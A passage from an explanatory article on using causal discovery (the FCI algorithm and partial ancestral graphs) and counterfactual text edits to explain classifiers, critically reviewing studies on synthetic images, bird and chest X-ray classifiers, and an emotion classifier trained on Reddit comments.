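One of these rules can use data to rule out an unmeasured confounder. Suppose A and B are joined with an arrowhead at B, B and C are also joined, and A and C are not. If B were a collider, the algorithm would already have found it, so the B–C edge must have a tail at B, which makes B a cause of C. For example, suppose mentions of birthdays and holidays are unrelated to each other, both are associated with joyful words, and neither is related to the label once joyful words are held fixed. Joyful words are then a collider between birthdays and holidays, and the rule gives "joyful words → Ŷ". If a hidden factor explained the link between joyful words and the label, joyful words would be a collider between birthdays and that factor, so holding them fixed would have made birthdays and the label dependent.

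The original algorithm had five orientation rules, which found all the arrowheads that the data could support. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), six later rules did the same for tails. If the test results were perfect, no method based on the same independence tests could identify more arrowheads or tails.

### Reading the edges

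The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG). It represents all the causal graphs that would produce the same pattern of independence, including graphs with hidden factors. Colombo and colleagues define the marks exactly. If an edge between A and B has an arrowhead at B, then B is not a cause of A in any of these graphs. If it has a tail at B, then B is a cause of A in all of them. (They also allow for unmeasured factors that determine which cases enter the sample, which Sani and colleagues set aside.)

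| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The feature is a cause of the label |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Neither causes the other; a hidden factor influences both |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | The feature is a cause, or a hidden factor influences both, or both are true |
| Z₁ ∘–∘ Z₂ | Either feature may cause the other, a hidden factor may influence both, or there may be a combination |
| No edge | The two are independent once some set of measured features is held fixed |

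The label can't cause a feature, so every edge that touches Ŷ has an arrowhead there, and ∘–∘ can appear only between features. A plain arrow means that a feature has some influence, but a hidden factor may also contribute to the correlation, and the arrow doesn't show how strong the influence is.

A missing edge doesn't mean that a feature has no influence, because its effect may pass through another feature. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary prediction, where the aim is to explain an outcome in the data rather than a classifier's label. One feature influences the outcome only through a second feature. A standard importance score gives the first feature little weight because the second already provides the information, but changing the first would have a large effect on the outcome. In other examples, a feature that the outcome causes gets a high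 score, although changing that feature wouldn't affect the outcome. This last mistake can't occur with a predicted label.

### A missing circle

Sani and colleagues tested the method on artificial images for which they knew the causes. Each black-and-white image could contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), along with random noise. An imaginary research subject looks at the image and responds (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0):

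U₁, U₂ ~ Uniform(0, 1)

H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)  V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)  C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)

R ~ Bernoulli( expit(0.75H + 0.5C) )

Y ~ Bernoulli( expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C) )

Bernoulli(p) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and expit(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Only vertical bars and circles influence the response. The probability that it is 1 is 38% with neither, 78% with just a circle, 88% with just a vertical bar and 98% with both. Horizontal bars and circles make rectangles more likely, but rectangles don't affect anything. U₁ makes one kind of bar more likely and the other less likely, so a vertical bar appears in a third of images with a horizontal bar and two thirds of images without one.

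Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, and it was right on 81% of 2,000 new images. The best possible classifier under these equations answers 1 whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle, and is right 81.4% of the time, so the network had probably learned nearly everything there was to learn.

They then left circles out of the feature table, as an analyst who hadn't thought of them would, and ran FCI on H, V, R and the network's output Ŷ. We can follow what happens by assuming that the network behaves like the best possible classifier.

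The classifier outputs 1 for 67% of images with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without. The paper describes horizontal bars as unrelated to the response unless one holds rectangles fixed, but that doesn't follow from its equations. The difference disappears once V is held fixed, because with or without a horizontal bar, the classifier always outputs 1 when there is a vertical bar and does so half the time when there isn't. FCI therefore deletes the edge between H and Ŷ. It also deletes the edge between V and R, which are independent given H.

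Rectangles, by contrast, remain associated with the classifier's output. Among images with no vertical bar, the classifier outputs 1 for 54% of those with a rectangle and 42% of those without. This is because rectangles often appear with circles, which aren't in the table. Conditioning on any combination of the measured shapes therefore doesn't remove the association, and the edge between R and Ŷ stays in the graph.

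Four edges are left, forming a ring: H–V, V–Ŷ, Ŷ–R and R–H. V and R are independent given H, and Ŷ wasn't needed to make them so. This makes Ŷ a collider and puts an arrowhead at Ŷ on both its edges. H and Ŷ are independent given V, and R wasn't needed, so R is a collider too. The edge between R and Ŷ now has an arrowhead at each end:

V ∘→ Ŷ  R ↔ Ŷ

Sani and colleagues report these edges. The graph correctly shows that vertical bars may be a cause and that rectangles aren't. The double-headed arrow also shows that something missing from the table influences the output, but not that it is a circle. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder. To identify it here, an analyst would have to compare images with and without rectangles and work out what else differs.

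Sani and colleagues also conclude that changing the horizontal bars would make no difference to the output. They built the simulation so that this is true, but the graph alone doesn't establish it. Under FCI's rules, the edge between H and V keeps an open mark at both ends, so horizontal bars might cause vertical bars and influence the output through them. An analyst who knew that horizontal bars don't cause vertical bars could also give FCI that information.

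In the simulation, the researchers could not verify that the network had learned the true causes. The 2023 version fixes this. Sani and colleagues trained a network to detect the individual shapes, with triangles in place of rectangles, and fed its answers into a simple logistic regression. The regression's weights showed that the final output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. When they left horizontal bars out of the table, FCI again marked vertical bars as a possible cause and joined triangles to the output with a double-headed arrow.

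### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two real classifiers. The first sorted photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows, with an accuracy of 87%. The feature table covered 3,538 photographs and the 26 merged attributes. To see how much the graph depended on the sample, they resampled the data with replacement 50 times and ran FCI on each new sample. An attribute's *edge stability* is the share of runs in which it has a → or ∘→ edge into the label.

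In the earlier version of the study, the most stable attributes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. In the 2023 version, they were size, eye colour and bill shape, although the discussion still lists wing shape and wing pattern as important. The network's reported accuracy was the same, but the researchers had lowered the p-value threshold of the independence tests from 0.05 to 0.00001, so an edge needed much stronger evidence to be kept. This seems to have changed the main finding. Measuring stability over resamples could not reveal the threshold's effect, because every run used the same threshold.

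The second classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. The table covered 239 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resamples, the stable possible causes were a partial collapse of the lung (atelectasis), fluid around it (effusion) and abnormal material in its tissue (infiltration), all of which are relevant to pneumonia. Lumps in the lung had no stable edge.

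This is reassuring, but the choice of images weakens the evidence. The 119 images without pneumonia came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every finding in the table should belong to one of the 120 pneumonia images. For that reason alone, the labels of any reasonably accurate classifier would correlate with the findings.

Robeer and colleagues criticise the study for assessing neither fidelity nor stability. This is a little harsh on stability, which the resamples do address, but fair on fidelity, since neither study measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the attributes account for.

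### What the graph assumes

FCI gives correct results only under certain conditions, and an explanation can fail in a different way for each.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence once its direct causes are fixed. This assumption lets an analyst infer a cause from a correlation. Without it, two features could correlate with no causal connection, not even through a hidden factor, and an edge would have no causal meaning. The tests also treat each text as a separate observation, so if a hundred comments are copies of one joke, any coincidence in its wording counts a hundred times.

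*Faithfulness* is the reverse condition, that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and not because two influences cancel out. Suppose joyful words push a classifier towards "positive" but also make comments longer, and length pushes it away by the same amount. Joyful words and the label would then be independent, and FCI would delete the edge between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation can have the same effect in a limited sample. In the simulation, rectangles tend to appear with circles, which raise the output, but also with horizontal bars, which tend to appear with fewer vertical bars and so with a lower output. The ideal classifier answers 1 for 76% of images with a rectangle and 73% of those without. A test on 2,000 images could easily miss this gap of 3 points. FCI would then delete the edge between rectangles and the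 output at the start, removing the only sign of the missing circles.

The features must not determine one another. Suppose a table includes both "has no capital letters" and "has at least one capital letter", and the classifier responds to capitals. Holding either feature fixed makes the other constant, and a constant is independent of everything. FCI would therefore delete both features' edges to the label, and the graph would not show that capitals, the most important feature, affect it. Such obvious duplicates are easy to remove, but a reading grade computed from other features in the table causes the same kind of problem.

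Finally, the tests have to give the right answers, which in practice requires enough data. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, consider this the most fragile of the usual assumptions. A test that wrongly finds dependence leaves an extra edge in the graph. Wrongly finding independence can do more harm, because it removes a real edge and may record the wrong separating set. FCI uses the separating sets to place arrowheads, so one mistake can spread to other edges.

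The tests become weaker as they hold more variables fixed. If an analyst fixes four bird attributes with five values each, 3,538 photographs are split among 625 groups, an average of fewer than six per group. Sani and colleagues therefore allowed at most four fixed attributes. Colombo and colleagues report that with a limit like this, the arrowheads and tails are still correct if the tests are, but FCI can determine fewer of them. Missing edges are hardest to trust in small samples, because a test with too little data can miss a real influence. With 239 X-rays, the absence of an edge for lumps is weak evidence that the classifier ignores them.

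FCI doesn't assume that the table includes every common cause, so its answer is often vague. If the data can't rule out confounding anywhere, every edge into the label will be ∘→. Sani and colleagues take this to mean that the chosen features and background knowledge aren't enough to identify the causes, not that the analysis has failed.

### Bins and encodings

The χ² test works on categories, so an analyst has to divide features such as length into bins. Averin and colleagues explain that the test then measures independence between the binned features, which may differ from independence between the original features.

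Suppose that longer comments contain more question marks and are more often labelled "negative", but that question marks have no effect on the label. Half the comments in the "long" bin are of medium length, and 60% of these have a question mark and 60% are "negative". The other half are very long, and both figures are 90%. At any exact length, question marks and the label are independent. Within the bin, however, 78% of comments with a question mark are "negative", compared with 66% of those without one. Because length still varies within the bin, conditioning on the bin doesn't remove this association, and FCI keeps an edge between question marks and the label that it should have deleted.

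Finer bins would reduce this problem but leave fewer texts in each. Averin and colleagues note that coarse bins can make tests steadier in very small samples, but often hide weak relationships. No choice of bins preserves every relationship between the original values. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) treat the binned values as an imperfect record of underlying continuous values and use them to test whether the continuous values are independent. Earlier tests of this kind first reduced every feature to two values, which lost information.

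Tests designed for numbers don't work well on categories, so categories are often one-hot encoded, which gives each one its own column of ones and zeros. If passengers on a ship travel in first, second or third class, the three columns always add up to 1, so any two determine the third. Fisher's z-test, a standard test for numerical data, then fails because it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, avoid this problem by running FCI twice, once without the first category of each feature and once without the last, and merging the two graphs.

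Salgado and colleagues tried their method on data about 891 passengers of the *Titanic*, with survival as the outcome. Both runs identified sex and ticket class as influences on survival, in line with a decision tree and with SHAP scores. But the program chose the bins for age and fare to be as informative as possible about survival, which can exaggerate their links with it, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They acknowledge that their binning choices affect the graph and that they haven't tested the method on data with known causes.

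The rule for merging the two graphs also affects whether a link appears in the result. In January, Salgado and colleagues kept an edge if it appeared in either graph, and left it undirected if the two runs disagreed about its direction. In May, in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026), they deleted edges whose direction the runs disagreed about. The May paper advises treating the edges as candidate hypotheses rather than confirmed causes.

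An analyst can check how much the choice of bins, encodings and test thresholds matters by repeating the analysis with different ones and reporting which edges into the label appear every time. An edge that appears only when "long" means more than 20 words is probably a product of the binning. Edges that appear in every run are better candidates for testing with edited texts, though a confounder that FCI failed to detect could also produce such an edge.

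## A worked case: a classifier of emotion in Reddit comments

In 2023, Robeer and colleagues adapted Sani and colleagues' method from images to text and called the result Global Causal Analysis. They added a separate graph for each label and three checks that don't require knowing the true causes. They also published enough numbers for readers to recheck some of their conclusions, but those numbers don't support all of them.

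### From 28 labels to four

The comments come from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments. Between three and five people read each comment and chose from 27 emotions, such as gratitude and annoyance, or "neutral". Robeer and colleagues merged these 28 labels into four broader ones and dropped every comment whose emotions fell under more than one of the four. For example, they kept a comment marked with caring, love and optimism, because all three count as positive, but dropped one marked with joy and sadness. This left 50,063 comments, 5,027 of them in the test set.

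| Label | Emotions it covers | Comments with this correct label | Comments the classifier gave this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12, including joy, amusement and desire | 1,863 | 1,932 |
| Neutral | None | 1,606 | 1,546 |
| Negative | 11, including anger, fear and grief | 1,070 | 1,002 |
| Ambiguous | Confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise | 488 | 547 |

The merged "positive" label covers so many emotions that a comment can be positive without sounding joyful. Comments with mixed feelings, about 14% of the collection, were dropped, so the explanation doesn't show how the classifier handles them.

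Robeer and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa on about 40,000 comments and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. That version classified 73.1% of the test comments correctly. The rest of the analysis uses only this model's predictions, shown in the last column.

### Twenty graphs

Robeer and colleagues ran the FCI algorithm on each of their three groups of features (task, robustness and fairness) and on all 24 features together. They ran it on each of these four sets with five versions of the predicted label, which produced 20 graphs. The five versions were the four-way label and a one-versus-rest label for each of "positive", "neutral", "negative" and "ambiguous".

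FCI used the χ² test with a threshold of 0.05. As in Sani and colleagues' study, it could not draw an arrow from the label to a feature. On a laptop, a graph of the 13 task features took 2.4 seconds on average, and a graph of all 24 features took 220 seconds.

They discuss three of the graphs in detail:

| Graph | Plain arrow into the label (→) | Double-headed arrow (↔) |
|---|---|---|
| Task features, "positive" against the rest | Joy words, valence | Emojis, dominance |
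| Robustness features, "neutral" against the rest | Number of sentences | None |
| All 24 features, four-way label | Arousal, dominance, number of sentences | Disgust words, valence |

In the first graph, joy words and valence (the average positiveness of the words) influence whether the classifier outputs "positive". Trust words influence the output indirectly, through joy words. Emojis and dominance correlate with the label only because of some factor missing from the table. Words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness form a separate cluster with no causal path to "positive".

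Robeer and colleagues take this as a good sign, because the classifier seems to rely on positive evidence when it predicts "positive". But one would also expect angry words to count against "positive". Perhaps valence already captures their effect, since angry words lower the average, or perhaps the tests failed to detect it.

In the second graph, lower case and active voice have no edges. The character count, word count, sentence count and reading grade are all linked to one another by edges with open marks at both ends. Only the sentence count has an edge to "neutral".

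The data don't justify making that edge a plain arrow, because a hidden factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose that comments telling a story have more sentences and are less often "neutral", but that the number of sentences has no effect of its own. Suppose also that extra sentences bring extra words and characters. All the length features would then correlate with the label, but the correlations of the others would vanish once the number of sentences was fixed, which is the pattern in the graph. FCI should therefore have left the mark open (∘→). None of the ten edges into a label in the table above has an open mark, which is surprising because FCI often can't rule out confounding. The software may have turned the ban on arrows *from* the label into full arrows *to* it.

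The third graph has arrows from arousal, dominance and the number of sentences to the four-way label. Male words, female words, the forum and mentions of a name form a separate group with no link to the label. Emojis, active voice, lower case, non-binary words and mentions of a religion have no edges to anything.

### Can the features predict the label?

A graph of the 24 features is worth reading only if they have more than a little to do with the classifier's output. The graph makes no predictions to compare with the classifier's, so Robeer and colleagues rely on Z-fidelity. Their flexible model is a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote. They split the comments into five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until every comment has a prediction. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent. The last two rows, which are not in their paper, show the scores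 possible without using any feature.

| | Four-way label | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 features | 42.0 | 59.8 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 3.5 |
| Task (13) | 39.0 | 58.0 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 6.6 |
| Robustness (6) | 28.5 | 40.7 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| Fairness (5) | 21.3 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Always the same answer | 21.3 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Random guesses at the label's true rate | 29.4 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 19.9 | 10.9 |

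Robeer and colleagues call the features "very informative" about the four-way label and about "positive". They say the same of most of the feature sets for "neutral" and "negative". The last two rows make this claim hard to accept as it stands.

Someone who answers "positive" for every comment finds all 1,932 comments with that label, so recall is 100%. The answer is right for 1,932 of 5,027 comments, so precision is 38.4%. For a label that the classifier gave to n comments, the F1 score of this strategy is

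F1 = 2n / (5,027 + n)

which gives 55.5% for "positive". The best forest scored 59.8%, an improvement of about four percentage points. For "negative" the improvement is one point. For "neutral" and "ambiguous", the best forests scored 14 and 11 points *less* than someone who always gives that answer.

### Why a low score proves little

The features may still contain information about "neutral" or "ambiguous". A random forest normally predicts a label only when the label's estimated probability is above 50%. For a rare label this may hardly ever happen, even if a feature makes a large difference to its probability.

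Suppose that 1,000 of 5,000 comments contain a question mark, and that the classifier labels 400 of these "ambiguous", along with 150 of the other 4,000. A question mark then makes the label more than ten times as likely (40% against 3.75%). But "not ambiguous" is still more likely for every comment, so a forest that uses only question marks never predicts "ambiguous", and its F1 score is zero. Lowering the cut-off so that the forest predicts "ambiguous" for every comment with a question mark would raise the score to 52% without adding any information.

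The table contains a sign of this problem. The forest for "ambiguous" scored 8.3% with the six robustness features but only 3.5% with all 24, which include those six. Adding features can't remove information, so the drop must come from how the forest uses them and where it sets the threshold for a positive prediction.

Random guessing that matches each label's frequency is a fairer baseline than always giving the same answer, because a forest trained for accuracy won't predict "positive" every time. The task features clearly beat this baseline for "positive" (58.0% against 38.4%) and "negative" (34.1% against 19.9%), but for "neutral" they score only two points above it.

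A measure without a cut-off would be even better. One option is to measure how often the forest gives a comment with the label a higher probability than a comment without it. Zhong and colleagues used a similar pairwise score for descriptions. The forest's score is about 80% in the question-mark example, compared with 50% for useless features.

The four-way result is more encouraging. Robeer and colleagues don't explain how they average the F1 scores of the four labels. If they weight each label by its frequency, always answering "positive" scores 21.3%, the same as the forest with the fairness features, so that forest had probably learned to answer "positive" nearly every time. With all 24 features the score was 42.0%, clearly better than random guessing or always answering "positive". With the robustness features alone it was 28.5%, about the same as random guessing.

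Robeer and colleagues infer from the low fairness scores that indicators of protected attributes barely affect the classifier. That inference needs more caution, because a rare feature can strongly affect a classifier without improving the score, as mentions of a disability do in the toxicity filter example. For example, if the classifier labelled 24 of 50 comments that mention a religion "negative" (48%, compared with 20% overall), the forest's F1 score could still be zero, as it is in the table.

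Z-fidelity also tests only the list of features, so it would be the same if someone had drawn the graph at random. In the "neutral" graph, only the number of sentences has an edge to the label. If that is correct, the other five robustness features should add nothing once the number of sentences is known, so a forest given the number of sentences alone should predict "neutral" about as well as one given all six. Robeer and colleagues don't report this comparison.

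### Checks against common sense

The second check has an automatic part and a manual part. The automatic part confirms that the graph obeys the rules the analyst gave the algorithm, such as the ban on arrows from the label to a feature. All three published graphs pass. The automatic part catches software faults, but passing it isn't evidence about the classifier.

In the manual part, someone who knows the subject checks whether the features are related in the ways they would expect. Longer comments should have more characters, words and sentences, and these three features are indeed linked. Words for negative emotions also go together, as expected.

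The manual check is easy to pass because nobody writes down in advance what would count as failure. Robeer and colleagues note that researchers usually regard valence, arousal and dominance as independent aspects of emotion, whereas the graphs link them closely. They call this important but still treat the graph as having passed. Also, almost all the expectations people can check this way concern relations between features, while the graph is meant to show how the features relate to the label.

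### A stability score close to 1

For the third check, Robeer and colleagues measure how much each graph changes when the comments do. They take five random samples of 80% of the comments and run FCI on each. They then remove all the arrowheads, tails and open marks, so that each pair of variables is either linked or not. A majority vote over the five graphs produces an agreement graph. If the original graph differs from it on d pairs, and there are m variables including the label, then

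stability = 1 − d / ( m(m − 1)/2 )

The 20 graphs averaged 0.988, and nine scored exactly 1. Robeer and colleagues conclude that the graphs are very stable and fit well. However, the score has several weaknesses.

The graph is supposed to show whether valence is a cause or a mere correlate, but the comparison leaves out the edge marks that distinguish the two. The score could still be 1 if valence had a plain arrow to "positive" in two of the samples and a double-headed arrow in the other three.

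The score also counts every pair of variables equally, and most pairs have no edge in either graph. The lowest score, 0.93, came from the graph of the fairness features and "neutral". That graph has six variables, which make 15 pairs, so a single disagreement gives 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93. Twenty-five variables make 300 pairs, so a score of 0.98 allows five to seven disagreements. The graph for the four-way label has five edges into the label. If resampling removed all five and changed nothing else, the score would still be 0.98.

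Constantinou (2019), in *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function*, shows how counting errors in this way favours graphs with few edges. In one of his examples, the true graph has 10 variables and 10 edges. A learned graph that finds five of the edges and adds five false ones makes 10 errors. A graph with no edges at all also makes 10 errors, although it is useless. Constantinou therefore proposes weighting edges and missing edges by how common they are:

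balanced score = ½ × ( TP/a + TN/i − FP/i − FN/a )

Here a is the number of pairs with an edge in the true graph and i is the number without one. TP and TN are the numbers of edges and absent edges that the learned graph gets right, FP is the number of false edges it includes, and FN is the number of true edges it misses. The empty graph now scores 0 and the half-right graph scores 0.36.

Suppose that the agreement graph for all 24 features has 30 edges, and that the explanation contains 27 of them and three edges that are not in the graph. The published formula gives 0.98, and Constantinou's gives 0.89. An explanation with no edges would score 0.90 and 0 respectively.

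One can also ask what a random graph would score. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, recommends making this comparison whenever researchers evaluate a causal discovery algorithm. In her example, the true graph links eight of ten possible pairs, and random graphs with seven edges reach a median precision of 86% and a median recall of 75%. Both would look respectable in a published evaluation. If two graphs with a and b edges have nothing to do with each other, and there are M possible pairs, the expected number of shared edges is

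a × b / M

Two random graphs with 30 edges each and 300 possible pairs share three edges on average and disagree on 54 pairs, which gives a stability of 0.82. With 10 edges each, the stability is 0.94. So 0.98 is better than chance for graphs of this size, but it is much closer to the chance level than to zero, and the gap above chance shrinks as the graphs become sparser. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) follows Petersen's advice. For each trial, it generates a random graph with the same number of edges as the learned one and reports how often the random graph does at least as well.

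Any two of the five samples share about 80% of their comments, so they vary less than independent samples would. As with Sani and colleagues' bird graphs, resampling also can't reveal the effect of the bins or the threshold, because these are the same in every run. The scoring method is based on one that compared graphs produced by different algorithms from the same data, which would be a harder test. For readers who mainly care about the label, it is more useful to report how often each edge into the label appears, as Sani and colleagues do, than to give one number for the whole graph.

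### Arrows that contradict each other

The first graph has a plain arrow from valence to "positive", which means that valence is a cause of that label. The third has a double-headed arrow between valence and the four-way label, which means that valence isn't a cause of it. These can't both be true. The "positive" label is a one-versus-rest recoding of the four-way label, so any edit that moves a comment into or out of "positive" also changes its four-way label.

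The longer list of features doesn't explain the difference. Adding features can remove an edge if the effect passes through one of the new ones, but the original feature would still be an indirect cause. At least one of the two marks must therefore be wrong. The first graph is easier to believe, since it would be odd for a sentiment classifier not to respond to the positiveness of words.

Other differences between the graphs may not be contradictions. Dominance is a cause of the four-way label in the third graph but not of "positive" in the first, which is possible if it helps to separate "negative" from "neutral". Joy words have an arrow to "positive" but no direct edge to the four-way label, so their effect on that label would have to pass through another feature.

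Emojis have an edge to "positive" in the one-versus-rest graph but no edges in the third graph. The difference could be due to statistical power. For a yes-or-no feature, the χ² total has to exceed 3.84 to count as evidence of a link with a yes-or-no label, and 7.81 when there are four labels. A weak link that concerns only "positive" can pass the first test and fail the second, so the one-versus-rest contrast can reveal links that an analysis of all the labels misses.

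A longer list also gives FCI more chances to delete an edge by mistake, especially as Robeer and colleagues set no limit on how many features a test could hold fixed. They describe binning only for features that aren't whole numbers, so the number of characters was presumably not binned. If the comments have 150 different lengths, holding length fixed leaves about 34 comments in each group, and holding a second feature fixed leaves far fewer.

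The reading grade adds to the difficulty because other features in the table come close to determining it. The only input missing from the table is the number of syllables, which closely follows the number of characters. Once the characters, words and grade are fixed, the number of sentences can hardly vary, so a test is unlikely to detect its effect. The arrow from the number of sentences to "neutral" remained, but it might reflect something else, such as average sentence length, which isn't a separate feature.

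The paper shows only three of the 20 graphs, and any two of these differ in both their features and their label. To find out which edges depend on the choice of features, an analyst could keep the label fixed and add one feature at a time. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda, Faller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check for causal discovery in general, which is to exclude a pair of variables while learning the causal model and then test the model on that pair.

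### More sentences or fewer?

The "neutral" graph links the label to the number of sentences, but doesn't show whether short or long comments are more likely to be "neutral", because the χ² test detects any departure from independence, whatever its direction. The link could be just as strong if two-sentence comments were often "neutral" and both shorter and longer ones were not. More joy words probably do make "positive" more likely, but most readers will assume this from their knowledge of language, not from the graph.

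A feature can affect each of the four labels differently, so its effect has no single direction. For example, arousal could make "negative" more likely and "neutral" less likely without affecting the other two labels. The separate graphs for each label help because a feature's effect on one label can have a direction.

The graphs don't show the size of an effect either. If an analyst splits the 5,027 comments in half by some feature, and about 31% of all comments are "neutral", a gap of 2.6 percentage points between the halves' "neutral" shares is enough to pass the χ² test at the 5% level. A gap ten times as large would produce the same arrow.

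An analyst could fix much of this by printing a small table next to each arrow. The table would compare comments that have similar values on the other features, and show the share labelled "neutral" among those with one, two, three or more sentences. Robeer and colleagues list estimating effect sizes and directions, by editing the texts, as future work. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) score each feature of an image classifier's input by the probability that intervening on it would be sufficient to produce the label.

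### After 2023

Robeer and colleagues also planned to test the graphs with domain experts, developers and users, but their later publications focused on other methods. *The Explabox* (2024) presents an open-source toolkit for examining text classifiers, developed at the Dutch national police. The toolkit explains a whole classifier with typical example texts and lists of frequent or informative words, and single decisions with LIME, SHAP and several other methods. It can also measure how changes to the texts, such as putting them in capitals, affect a classifier's performance. The paper doesn't list causal graphs among the toolkit's methods.

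Robeer's doctoral thesis is titled *Beyond Trust: A Causal Approach to Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*. Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms* describes the thesis's main products as the toolkit and a "what-if machine", which rewrites a message in realistic ways to see whether the classifier's answer changes. It doesn't mention testing the graphs with users.

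Two studies of explanations in police work suggest that such a test could go badly. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that, even with an explanation, police officers trusted an AI system's recommendation only when it confirmed what they already thought (reported in ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment*, 2023). Herrewijnen, Loerakker and Vredenborg, in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, found that users cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it was interpretable.

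Neither study used causal graphs, and data scientists are more likely to read one than officers on duty are. A useful experiment would plant a known fault in a classifier, such as labelling any comment with a question mark "negative", and compare how often data scientists find it with the graph, with a plain table of rates, and with neither.

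## Testing a feature by editing the text

A causal graph learned from unedited texts can suggest that joyful words make a classifier output "positive". An analyst can test this by adding a joyful word to a comment, running the classifier again and recording how far the output moves. The analyst sees the output for both versions of the comment, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The test can also be repeated on thousands of comments. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same text, the difference between the two outputs is the exact effect of the edit.

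Writing the second version is the hard part. It should be a *counterfactual text*, which changes one feature and keeps everything else as close as possible to the original. Few edits achieve this, so much of the research concerns how to produce such texts and how far to trust results from imperfect ones.

### CaCE and ICaCE

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) introduced a measure for image classifiers that researchers now also use for text. The causal concept effect of a yes-or-no feature Z on a classifier f is

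CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(Z = 1) ] − E[ f(X) | do(Z = 0) ]

Here E is an average over texts, and "do" again means setting the feature. The individual version, for a single text x with the counterfactual version x′, is

ICaCE(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

The average ICaCE over many texts is an estimate of the CaCE. In this invented example, the output is the probability of "positive" and each edit adds a joyful word:

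| Original | Edited version | Before | After | ICaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I moved house on Monday. | I happily moved house on Monday. | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
| My train is late again. | So happy my train is late again. | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| Thanks, that worked. | Thanks, that happily worked. | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| I'm not sure about this. | I'm not happy about this. | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

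The average is +0.13. Unlike an arrow in a causal graph, this number shows the effect's size and direction, although an average can hide effects that cancel out. It also avoids the mistake in the earlier emoji example, because the classifier there ignored emojis, so adding or removing one would give an ICaCE of zero for every comment.

In a classifier with several labels, an edit produces one probability shift per label, and the shifts add up to zero. Suppose adding an exclamation mark raises the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" by 0.10 each and lowers that of "neutral" by 0.20. In a one-versus-rest contrast, the mark's effect on "positive" is 0.10. In a contrast between "positive" and "negative", the effect is the difference between their shifts, which is zero. The measured effect therefore depends on the choice of foil, just as it does in a comparison of rates.

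### A change alone, or with its consequences

Suppose a classifier rates job applicants from their personal statements. It ignores gender but gives higher ratings for more years of experience. Changing "he" to "she" in a statement does not change the rating. But one could also ask what the applicant would have written if he had been a woman, in a society where women have fewer chances to gain experience. That statement would mention fewer years of experience, and the rating would be lower.

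Editing only the pronoun measures the *direct effect* of gender. If the edit also changes experience to reflect gender's influence on it, it measures the *total effect*. Experience is then a *mediator*, a feature that passes on part of gender's influence. Features that influence the edited one stay fixed in both cases.

The direct effect is better for determining whether the classifier responds to gender. The total effect is better for predicting how the classifier's ratings would differ between men and women in a given population, but it depends on a causal model of that population as well as on the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues build this dependence into their framework for image classifiers. An intervention on one feature first passes through a causal model of the features, and the result becomes a new input for the classifier. They stress that people have to interpret the explanation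 under the same assumptions used to produce it.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

For years, nobody could say how good most explanations of text classifiers were, because there was no large set of realistic edited texts to compare them with. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built one, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid online workers to rewrite the reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers checked each aspect, and five rated each text from one to five stars.

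The researchers then trained a BERT classifier to predict the stars and measured how far each edit moved its prediction:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings (stars) | Change in BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The order is the same in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. But BERT reacted about 40% more strongly than people did to service and ambiance, a difference that its accuracy could not have revealed.

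The collection's main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method had to estimate the ICaCE of an edit without access to the edited review. The simplest method used another real review with the aspects the edited version would have, and took the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. Most published methods did no better than this, including several that used the classifier's internal parameters.

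### Texts generated from a known causal model

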